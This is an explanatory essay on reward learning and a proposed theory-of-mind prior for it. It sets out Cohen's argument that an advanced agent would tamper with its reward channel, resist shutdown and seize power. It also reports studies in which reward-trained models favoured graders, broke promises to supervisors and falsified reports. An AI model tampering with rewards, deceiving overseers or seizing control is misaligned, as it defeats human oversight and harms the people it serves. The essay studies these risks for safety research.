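# Theory-of-mind priors for reward learning: explaining rewards by other people's experiences

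## Rewards, priors and theory of mind: the background

A theory-of-mind prior for reward learning is a proposed feature of AI systems that learn from rewards. Such a system receives numbers that are higher when it has done well, and to do well in new situations it must, in effect, work out what the numbers depend on. With this prior, the system would start out strongly inclined to explain the numbers by what some person experiences, such as pleasure or annoyance, and only weakly inclined to explain them by the equipment that delivers them.

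Suppose an AI assistant writes reports for Maria. She reads each one and types a score from 0 to 10 for how satisfied she is. Her computer saves the score in a file and displays it on a screen. A program then reads the file and passes the number to the assistant as its reward. On Monday the report is good and Maria types 8, so the file, the screen and the reward all show 8. On Tuesday the sales figures are wrong and she types 3, so all three show 3.

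The person hypothesis is that the reward is about Maria, so the number is high when she is satisfied and low when she isn't. Two record hypotheses instead tie the reward to something that records or carries the score, either the number on the screen or the number in the file. All three fit the data from Monday and Tuesday perfectly, and they will fit ten years of such data just as well, as long as Maria types what she feels and nothing breaks.

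The two hypotheses predict different rewards when Maria mistypes, the screen freezes, or somebody edits the file. The assistant could edit the file itself if it gained permission to write to Maria's disk. If it acts on the person hypothesis, it has no reason to replace a 3 with a 10, because Maria would be just as annoyed as before, but if it acts on the file hypothesis, that edit is better than any report it could write. Changing the process that delivers the reward, instead of doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage, is called reward tampering.

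### What a learner does with a reward

A reward signal is a number that a learning system receives and is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built around such signals, a program called the agent chooses actions, receives observations and rewards, and learns which actions lead to more reward later. The agent has to discover good actions by trying them, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its correct answer. Rewards also tend to come late. For example, an assistant that skips a source at nine in the morning may lose points for it at five in the afternoon. Most methods therefore have the agent estimate the total reward it can expect from a given situation onwards and use that estimate to choose actions.

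Some agents learn from rewards without a model of the world. After Monday's score of 8, training makes the assistant slightly more likely to write as it did on Monday, and the assistant needn't have any beliefs about Maria or files. Other agents build a model that predicts the results of each possible action, including the reward, and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such a model has to include some assumption about what the reward depends on.

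Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, thinks very capable agents will end up in the second group. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games for fifty rounds each. To score well, it must spend the early rounds guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, then use what it learned in the remaining rounds. He allows that a system for a narrow task may not need to do this. An assistant whose job keeps changing probably does, so it is fair to say that it needs a "hypothesis about the reward", even if no engineer wrote one down.

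The question applies to systems in wide use. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a "base policy", a network that only predicts text. It also points out that an agent whose reward differs even rarely from what its designers want can bring about very bad situations. Maria's satisfaction and Maria's file differ in just such rare cases.

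### Priors and inductive biases

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. For example, an image classifier trained on pictures of red apples and green pears could learn to sort them by colour or by shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, and they give different answers only for new cases such as a green apple. The bias can come from the design of the network, the choice of training data, or the procedure that adjusts the network.

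Researchers often say that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* takes up an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If that is right, it doesn't obviously help Maria. "The reward is the number in this file" looks like a short program, while "the reward is how satisfied Maria is" seems short only for a learner that already has a good model of people.

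In a learner that works with explicit probabilities, the bias takes the form of a prior, the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change it. For two competing hypotheses the handiest version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than the other before the learner sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The posterior odds are how many times more probable the first hypothesis is after the learner sees the evidence, and they become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

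Say the assistant starts at 1,000 to 1 for the person hypothesis over the file hypothesis. On an ordinary day both predict the reward equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. A thousand ordinary days later they are still 1,000 to 1. Then one evening Maria is delighted with a report, writes to the assistant to tell it so, and hits 3 when she meant 8. The file holds a 3 and the reward is 3. The file hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of practically 1. The person hypothesis, allowing for slips of the finger, gave it perhaps 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/100, and

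1,000 × 1/100 = 10

which leaves the person hypothesis ahead at 10 to 1. A second slip of the same kind would put it behind, at 1 to 10. Had the assistant started at even odds, the first slip alone would have left the person hypothesis at 1 to 100.

So on ordinary days the prior alone determines what the assistant concludes about its goal, and a large prior lets the assistant tolerate some unusual days. Deciding how much tolerance it needs, and whether it should count Maria's slip as evidence about its goal at all, is harder than the sum makes it look.

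### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and use them to predict what they will do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether a chimpanzee had this ability. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes a well-known test with two characters, Sally and Anne. Anne moves an object while Sally is away, and a child who has watched must say where Sally will look for it when she returns. To answer correctly that Sally will look in the old place, the child must separate what Sally believes from what the child knows. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner found in 1983 that typically developing four-year-olds could take another person's point of view in this way. Feelings require the same kind of inference. A colleague can't see Maria's satisfaction directly,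 but can make a good guess at it after watching her forward a report to her manager without changing a word.

### The proposal, and three things it resembles

The proposal is that the learner should start with a person-favouring prior. Before the first reward arrives, it should give the person hypotheses a total probability many times greater than the total for the record hypotheses.

The prior leaves open which person and which experience the reward is about. It could be Maria's satisfaction with the prose, her relief at having one task fewer, or the satisfaction of the manager who reads over her shoulder. The assistant can use the rewards to narrow these down. If scores rise whenever the reports are short, for example, it can conclude that Maria likes them short. The prior only gives hypotheses about people's experiences a head start. Record hypotheses keep some probability, and enough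 contrary evidence can still make them the most probable. Most current systems don't hold an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities, so in practice an inductive bias would have to serve as the prior.

The person-favouring prior requires some ability to infer mental states, which research on machine theory of mind pursues, since a learner can't favour hypotheses about satisfaction if it has no notion of satisfaction. The prior adds a use for that ability, which is to explain the reward. The review that describes the Sally and Anne test gives the example of self-driving cars, which will need to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict their behaviour. But a car can predict a pedestrian very well while its reward has nothing to do with how the pedestrian feels. Maria's assistant might likewise know her moods better than her friends do and still treat the number in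 the file as the thing to increase. The skill would then make matters worse. Cohen accepts in Hear This Idea that a system rewarded for statements its operator finds true might try to manipulate the operator, and a system that was better at inferring mental states would presumably be better at manipulation.

Rewarding an AI for kindness is different from giving it a person-favouring prior. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, objects that current methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a system's answers), concentrate on outward behaviour, and proposes combining theory of mind with kindness as a remedy. Kindness is then a goal for the system, whereas a person-favouring prior leaves the goal to the rewards and changes how the learner interprets them. A system could have either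 without the other. If Maria's employer started scoring the assistant for how kindly it treats her, the score would still reach the assistant through some file, and the assistant could take the reward to be about that file rather than about Maria. And the prior would not make the assistant kind if the person whose experience it tracked enjoyed seeing others humiliated.

When they first hear of the problem, most people suggest telling the system its goal in words, as one of Cohen's interviewers did. Cohen asked what the program would do with the words. A reinforcement learner would then have its actions, its observations and a string of text, and something must turn these into a rule for choosing actions that does what the text means. He had seen no convincing proposal for that step, though he didn't call it impossible.

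Language models complicate his answer because they do act on written instructions, such as "make Maria happy". But how readily a model acts on that sentence, and how it interprets it, depend partly on earlier training on rewards. If that training taught the model to produce whatever a rater scores highly, the instruction is subject to the same ambiguity it was supposed to remove. This suggests that written instructions don't replace the prior, but not that they are useless. A model trained on a lot of text about people may also well have acquired some person-favouring bias from it.

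### Where the idea comes from

The person-favouring prior has no established literature of its own. It combines existing lines of work by researchers who mostly had other goals.

The problem comes from research on AI safety. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent learning its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the referent is whatever the reward was supposed to report on. Cohen's interview includes a case very close to Maria's, in which a person at a computer enters how satisfied they are. It also contains the closest thing to a statement of the remedy. An interviewer asked whether training could show the agent that the equipment doesn't matter, for instance by sometimes covering the display with paper and marking the rewards from those moments as wrong. Cohen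 answered that a hypothesis about the equipment could accommodate each exception by becoming more complicated. He speculated that with enough exceptions the agent might come to ignore that hypothesis altogether, through "some huge inductive bias against it", and said he would like to see people study whether such approaches are reasonable.

Cohen's suggestion works by lowering the prior probability of the record hypotheses. He did not propose theory of mind as the source of that bias. That step is an inference that relies on psychology, including mathematical models of how observers work out beliefs and desires from behaviour, and experiments on how infants tell agents from objects and how adults understand praise and blame. The psychologists were studying people, and few of them were thinking about reward tampering. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, starts from neuroscience.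 In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he asks how inborn social drives could connect to concepts that each brain has to learn for itself.

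## Why the same rewards fit both the person and the screen

Cohen sets up his argument to rule out Maria's errors as the source of the trouble with her scores. She gets tired, mistypes, and may like a report that later turns out to be wrong. In Hear This Idea, he instead imagines a magic box that always displays exactly how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The natural plan is to show this number to a reinforcement learning agent and have the agent choose actions that raise it.

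### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

The number still has to get from the box to the computer that runs the agent. Cohen points a camera at the box, runs a program that reads the digits in the picture, and feeds the result to the agent as its reward. He thinks the same is true of economic data sent over the internet, since some physical system always has to carry the number.

Cohen describes two models that explain the agent's history of rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera picks up. The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation. Cohen took them from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in philosophy about why a thought is about a distant object, such as a tree, when it could just as well be about the light that reaches the eye from the tree. In another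 proximal model, the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the picture. The person hypothesis about Maria is a distal model, and the hypotheses about her screen and her file are proximal ones.

So far the camera has always picked up whatever the box displayed. To find out which model is right, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera picks up. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent puts a sheet of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The program reads 0.9 from the picture, so the reward is 0.9 and the agent drops the distal model.

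The result was certain in advance because every number that reaches the agent comes through the last link in the chain. If the agent breaks the chain earlier, the reward follows whatever lies on the agent's side of the break. Such tests can therefore refute a model about the box but never one about the last link. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large reward that people send because something in the world has satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

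When an interviewer asked where the reward was coming from, Cohen replied that both models are equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. An agent that believed the distal model on the ordinary data would not be mistaken.

### Six assumptions

Although holding up a sheet of paper harms nobody, Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward at people's expense. His conclusion depends on six assumptions.

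1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that never considered the question would never arrive at the proximal model.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what information is worth. This gives it a reason to experiment, where a less careful agent might pick one model and stick to it.
3. The distal model does not start out far more plausible than the proximal model. Otherwise the agent would treat the matter as settled and have nothing to test.
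4. Experiments cost little. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually come up with a cheap one. The assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because even a short experiment takes up much of the time it cares about.
5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can gain enough power to secure its reward for good, and a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to discover how.
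6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. People would try to stop the agent, so the argument needs a reason to think they would fail.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run something like the paper test and adopt the proximal model. Assumptions 5 and 6 mean it could act on that model and succeed.

An agent that adds up its rewards over a very long future gains something from every reduction in risk, so it would have a reason to take over the world even if it only wanted to keep a camera pointed at a good number. One of the interviewers suggested that it could instead seal the room and hold up sheets of paper. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen answered. If more effort can cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent will make the effort, because nobody has given it a reason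 to think the energy is better used elsewhere. The other suggestion was that the agent could hack its own computer and set the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so the hack would not secure reward for long unless the agent also stopped them from interfering. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), a short account for a general audience, Cohen and Hutter describe the outcome as a competition with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

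Cohen thinks that using other AI systems to guard the agent does not help much if those systems also learn from rewards. The advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever for staying out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions, as Cohen acknowledges. He says that the argument moves our uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, and he encourages researchers to design agents that break at least one of them. One of his own designs is a pessimistic agent that evaluates each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad, so it doesn't plan in the way assumption 2 requires. Another shuts the agent in a sealed room with its human operator and counts only rewards that arrive before the door opens, so that the agent can't gain power outside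 in time. Both designs leave the ambiguity about the reward in place and try to make it harmless, whereas a person-favouring prior would address the ambiguity itself by making assumption 3 false.

### When the distal model wins from the start

Cohen does not think the third assumption holds for every agent, and his counterexample is a program that plays chess. In the distal model, the program gets reward when it wins. The proximal model has to include a planet Earth, a computer there that is simulating a game of chess, and a reward that arrives when this computer evaluates the game as a win. This is vastly more complicated, and Cohen thinks a rational chess agent would spend no time on it. The agent would also struggle to test the proximal model, because it can only move pieces. To get a reward without winning, it might have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

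As the example shows, a proximal model is implausible when the agent has to describe the whole physical set-up just to state it. But most useful agents already have that description, because doing jobs in the real world requires a detailed model of computers, cameras and networks. Given such a model, the hypothesis that the reward depends on what the camera picks up adds very little complexity. Maria's assistant, for instance, can hardly work with her documents without knowing what a file is.

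A good model of Maria makes the person hypothesis simple in the same way, though Cohen doesn't draw this conclusion. But this only makes the two hypotheses about equally simple, which is enough for Cohen's argument. If this inference is right, skill at theory of mind can't make the third assumption false on its own. The learner would also need a bias that favours explanations in terms of people by much more than their simplicity warrants. Cohen and Hutter's phrase for this in The Conversation is "strong innate convictions" about such details of the world, and they write that an agent lacking them considers both models plausible.

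How sure the agent must be to skip a test depends on how much reward it could gain by testing. Cohen mentions an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than its rival and cares only about its next five rewards. If a reward is never more than 1, a test could gain the agent at most about five billionths of a reward in expectation, so it shouldn't run one. With the same odds and a trillion rewards ahead, the expected gain could be up to a thousand rewards, and a test that sacrificed little reward would be well worth running. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs to be more certain before it skips a test.

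The bias also has to favour the right goal. Cohen considers a chat assistant whose users sometimes say "perfect, that's great". Training might bias it so strongly that it never considers any goal except hearing words like these. Cohen describes this assistant as having a huge inductive bias about its reward while remaining open-minded about how to bring the words about, including by interfering with the microphone. A game-playing agent that is sure its goal is the score on the screen has the same problem. So it would not be enough for Maria's assistant to be convinced that the reward is about her praise, because praise is another signal of how she feels.

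An agent convinced of the right distal model would be much less dangerous. In the magic box example, an agent that really tries to raise the number on the box is, by construction, trying to make the world better, though Cohen adds that it might still seek power to make sure that everything goes well. An agent that believed its reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they are would also have a reason not to seize control, since "this person might not be satisfied if I take over the world". Cohen grants that satisfaction is not quite what we want an AI to maximise, but he expects that maximising it would at least require a fairly good world.

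### Learning the goal from behaviour

A reward is a single number that arrives through a single channel, so one might ask whether richer information would avoid the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward. It watches what people do, infers the goals behind their actions, and then pursues those goals itself.

Cohen argues that the ambiguity comes back because the agent can only learn from human actions that some machine has recorded. Each recorded action has the effect the person wanted and also puts a human-like action into the machine. An agent looking for the purpose behind the actions can settle on either effect. Suppose the assistant watches Maria edit its drafts and tries to work out what she wants. The distal model is that she wants clearer reports, and the proximal model is that she wants to fill the log with edits. An agent that adopted the proximal goal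 would take over the machine to keep such entries coming. Cohen and colleagues' published abstract reports an analogous failure for approximate solutions to assistance games, a formal setting in which an AI has to help a person whose goals it doesn't know.

Cohen says it may be "a bit more plausible" to dismiss the proximal model here than with rewards. He doesn't explain why in the interview. A likely reason is that nobody edits a report for the sake of the log. An agent that infers goals must already have some assumptions about which goals people tend to have, and reasonable assumptions would rank this goal among the least likely. If so, those assumptions already do part of what a person-favouring prior would do for rewards.

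### Does a trained system want reward at all?

Cohen assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward and only has to find out what the reward depends on. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks that training by reward usually doesn't produce such an agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward. Maria's assistant would be one if it chose a reward of 10 for a blank page over a reward of 0 for a report she loved.

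Turner bases his case on training methods in which a reward makes a network more likely to repeat, in similar situations, whatever it did just before the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements at those moments, so the training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Its training has never strengthened a tendency to go after the button, so Turner sees no reason why it would. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would retrain the robot to care about buttons and leave the trash on the floor.

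A common response is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, the agents that earn reward are also the ones that reach red objects. If the robot works in a blue room, it could equally have come to care about blue walls. He also cites evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness but produced people who care mostly about other things.

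In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't build a separate model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would seize its reward, but he doubts that real systems come close to AIXI. He also says he had not yet analysed reward training that starts from a language model, which is now the usual case. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before it receives its first reward, so unlike the trash robot, it may already have thoughts about the reward that training can strengthen.

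When an interviewer put Turner's view to him, Cohen first suggested doing without the word "reward". The agent in his series of unfamiliar video games must take some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. Whatever we call that observation, it reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. Cohen then asked whether a system could really get far more reward than any person could without trying to get reward. He sees little disagreement about narrow systems. Turner's side would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and he regards these as the same claim. He prefers his own wording because it makes clear that such an outcome takes "an enormous inductive bias".

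Cohen doesn't consider evolution a strong counterexample, because it is slow and can test a trait only on real people who have real children. Sperm banks, for instance, haven't existed long enough for evolution to shape human desires around them. A training algorithm with a model of the world, however, can test and correct an agent's behaviour in situations that have never occurred.

Cohen's first answer is convincing for an agent that has to keep learning what its task is. It is less convincing for a system that has finished training and receives no more rewards, though Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some settings. His second answer relies on the assumption that very high reward requires a search for reward. But a search for what Maria wants would do nearly as well wherever the score tracks what she wants, and those are the settings where the two goals are hard to tell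 apart.

Both men accept that a history of rewards fits many goals, but they differ over which goal training favours by default. Turner's account is encouraging for a person-favouring prior because it suggests where the bias could come from. If the assistant works out what Maria needs while it writes, and a good score follows, training strengthens the habit of thinking about her needs. By the same logic, if the assistant thinks about the scoring program while it writes, training strengthens that habit.

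### Tampering with a reward and gaming it

Trained systems often earn rewards that their designers would rather not have given, mostly without touching the machinery that delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates these cases from tampering. It distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Tampering weakens or breaks the connection between the observed reward and the task.

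An agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that this program receives. If Maria's assistant rewrote the program so that it always returned 10, it would be tampering with the reward function. If it changed a 3 to a 10 in her file or hung Cohen's sheet of paper in front of the camera, it would be tampering with the function's input. Everitt and colleagues exclude what they call gaming, in which the agent leaves the process alone and finds an unwelcome way to score well. The assistant would be gaming its reward if it padded every report because Maria tends to give long ones high marks.

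Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a motive to tamper. An agent can have a motive to tamper with something only if its actions affect that thing and that thing affects the reward. An assistant that can't influence Maria's file, even indirectly, therefore has no motive to edit it. The diagrams can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists. As a real case of tampering, the paper cites a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre, and pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

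The term "reward hacking" obscures some of these distinctions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two of its uses. In one, the reward function gives a high score to behaviour the designers don't want, so training strengthens it. In the other, a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. A model can do either without valuing reward for its own sake, so a high rate of reward hacking doesn't settle whether a system has adopted a proximal model.

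### What reward-trained language models pursue

In an early test for tampering in the strict sense, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model in 2024 on tasks that led it step by step towards cheating, then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. It almost never did. Turner would predict this result, but it is also compatible with Cohen's argument. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that an agent too weak to take over the world would do badly by tampering, because people would notice and switch it off.

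Later researchers have asked whether a model pursues what its users and developers want or a good score from the grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. This question is easier to test on today's models. As with Maria's Monday and Tuesday, the difficulty is that both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To get round this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI changed what a model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

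They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if some fact about the grader were true. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The facts concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and never how AI models responded, so that the model couldn't copy a described response.

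The first version of the experiment failed because a model that read that one party preferred a certain style often inferred that other parties must prefer it too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that writes what the grader likes may therefore be trying to please the user, using the grader's taste as a clue to the user's. A learner with a person-favouring prior should also treat a grader this way, as a source of information about people.

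Højmark and colleagues removed the ambiguity by setting the parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and the users wanted single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − rate of double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't

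A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still scored as slightly favoring the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that model, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method identifies a model that favors users.

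They then applied it to four training snapshots of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The snapshots came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the model's tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little.

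The team also ran a test with higher stakes than the one on quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. In one condition it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other it had learned the opposite. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

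Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to hack their rewards. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that this matches Redwood's own impression of how strongly each model had learned to reward hack. It also describes a clear example from the o3 run. A user asked for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

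Anthropic's researchers have found signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite work including *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, for the finding that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehave more in unrelated situations. They interpret this as a sign that the grader's approval has become a goal separate from the task. They also report Anthropic's measurements inside its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

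EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next, whereas GPT-OSS models do so much more readily. If this is right, the same rewards can lead different networks to generalize differently, as one would expect if inductive bias determines how a network generalizes.

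There is also a dispute about why models follow the grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 LessWrong post, distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that past rewards trained into a model and that persist after the reason for them has gone. The post's example is that Claude Opus readily acknowledges that a user dislikes work that merely looks successful, yet it is nearly impossible to get the model to stop producing it. A model that was pursuing approval would stop. A researcher who co-wrote the Apollo and OpenAI study objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that the study had tried to show this. The post's writer agreed that they sometimes do, depending on the context. The 78-point gap is hard to explain by reflexes alone, since the two copies of the model differed only in the documents they had read. But the gap was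 measured in situations that resemble the model's training, and everyday use often doesn't.

In Maria's case, the evidence covers only part of the chain. A grader's verdict is closer to the agent than a user's wishes are, but further away than the number in a file or a memory cell. The results suggest that some models pursue the grader's verdict, and they don't show any model pursuing the number itself. The o3 run is also an unusual place to look for a person hypothesis, because automated graders checked the work and nobody had to feel anything when the tests passed. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested and point out that a model trained on people's ratings of conversations may behave differently. Researchers could adapt their method to find out by teaching a model that a rater's recorded score and her actual satisfaction differ in a particular kind of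 case, teaching a second copy the reverse, and seeing whether the model tries to raise the score or the satisfaction.

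## How strong the prior must be, and what it is a prior about

Cohen's "huge inductive bias" against the proximal model would come from marking some rewards as invalid. On Hear This Idea, he imagines an operator doing this with a button. The distal model needs no change, because the reward is still the number on the box. In the proximal model, the reward becomes the number the camera picks up while nobody is pressing the button, and some arbitrary value while somebody is. The button therefore makes the wrong hypothesis more complicated to state, though it doesn't make the camera harder to reach and Cohen didn't intend it to.

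A standard way to convert clumsiness into odds is to penalise a hypothesis for its length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an idealised learner that gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis twenty bits longer than its rival starts about a million to one behind. Cohen's idea therefore seems to need little extra length, since twenty bits is less than three typed characters, but only new kinds of exception add length. A learner can cover every press of the same button with a single clause, so the operator would have to keep inventing new kinds of exception.

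### What a million to one buys

Suppose that such tricks, or some other design, give Maria's assistant prior odds of a million to one in favour of the person hypothesis over the file hypothesis. The odds don't change on ordinary days, because both hypotheses predict the same reward. They change only when Maria's score doesn't match her feeling, as when she is delighted but types 3. If the reward on such a day has a 99% chance of matching the file under the file hypothesis and a 1% chance under the person hypothesis, the assistant divides its odds for the person hypothesis by 99 each time the reward matches the file.

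| Trials so far | Odds, person hypothesis to file hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 | about 10,100 to 1 |
| 2 | about 102 to 1 |
| 3 | about even |
| 4 | about 1 to 96 |

If Maria makes one such slip a month, the assistant gives up on the person hypothesis within four months. A stronger prior helps less than one might hope, because the number of trials needed to reach even odds grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds:

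trials = log(prior odds) ÷ log(likelihood ratio)

The assistant can survive three slips if its prior odds are a million to one, and four and a half if they are a billion to one. To survive thirty, it would have to start at about 10^60 to 1.

The table assumes that the assistant knows how Maria felt, but in practice it has to guess. Suppose it is only 90% sure that she was delighted. Under the person hypothesis, the 3 then means either that she slipped or that she wasn't delighted. Together these explanations give the 3 a probability of about 11%, so the trial favours the file hypothesis by only 9 to 1, and the prior lasts for six trials instead of three. Doubt about Maria's feelings makes the prior last longer, but partly by letting the assistant explain away evidence that it should heed.

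### When a test pays

Slips come at random, but the assistant could also create a mismatch itself by editing a score and waiting to see what reward arrives. A rational planner would compare the cost of doing this with what it expects to gain:

expected gain = probability of the file hypothesis × extra reward per step × number of steps

Let the probability be one in a million, let the test cost 1 unit of reward, and let control of the file be worth an extra 0.5 per step. With ten million steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.000001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5, so the test is well worth its cost. With a hundred thousand steps ahead the gain is 0.05, and the assistant should get on with its reports. (The "test" has to be a series of trials long enough to settle the matter, which means about four of the trials in the table.)

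The two sides balance at two million steps. How long that takes depends on how often rewards arrive. Maria scores one report each working day, so two million steps would take her about 8,000 years. An agent that receives a reward every second reaches that number in 23 days. Against deliberate tests, ten times the prior odds allow ten times the horizon. But any finite prior protects only up to some horizon, and the most useful agents may be the ones that plan furthest ahead.

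Designers could also limit how much reward tampering can bring. The experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reward the agent for reducing a drive modelled on a bodily need such as hunger, which provably caps its total reward. A standard learner tampered with the signal anyway. The paper treats this as a failure of the learner rather than the best response to the signal. The sum above therefore describes an ideal planner, and a real learner may tamper even when it has nothing to gain overall.

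Cohen and Hutter don't need a strong prior, because they change how the agent decides. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose operator types rewards at a keyboard in Oxford. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to test whether the reward follows the typing or the operator's wishes. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent judges an action by the lowest reward that any plausible model predicts. One plausible model is benign, and it predicts little reward for seizing the keyboard because that wouldn't satisfy the operator. The agent acts on that low prediction, however much reward the other model predicts.

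For such an agent, the person hypothesis only has to stay on the list of plausible models; it doesn't need to be a million times more probable than its rivals. After the four trials in the table, its probability would be about 1%, so the list would have to include models with probabilities at least that low. With enough models on the list, the agent becomes timid, as Cohen intends, because one of them will predict a poor result for almost any plan that nobody has tried before.

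### Priors that no evidence can move

If enough evidence can eventually overturn any finite prior, a designer might want a prior that evidence can't overturn. The crude method is to give the record hypotheses a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. A subtler method leaves their probability above zero but makes the agent expect such bad results from testing them that it never does.

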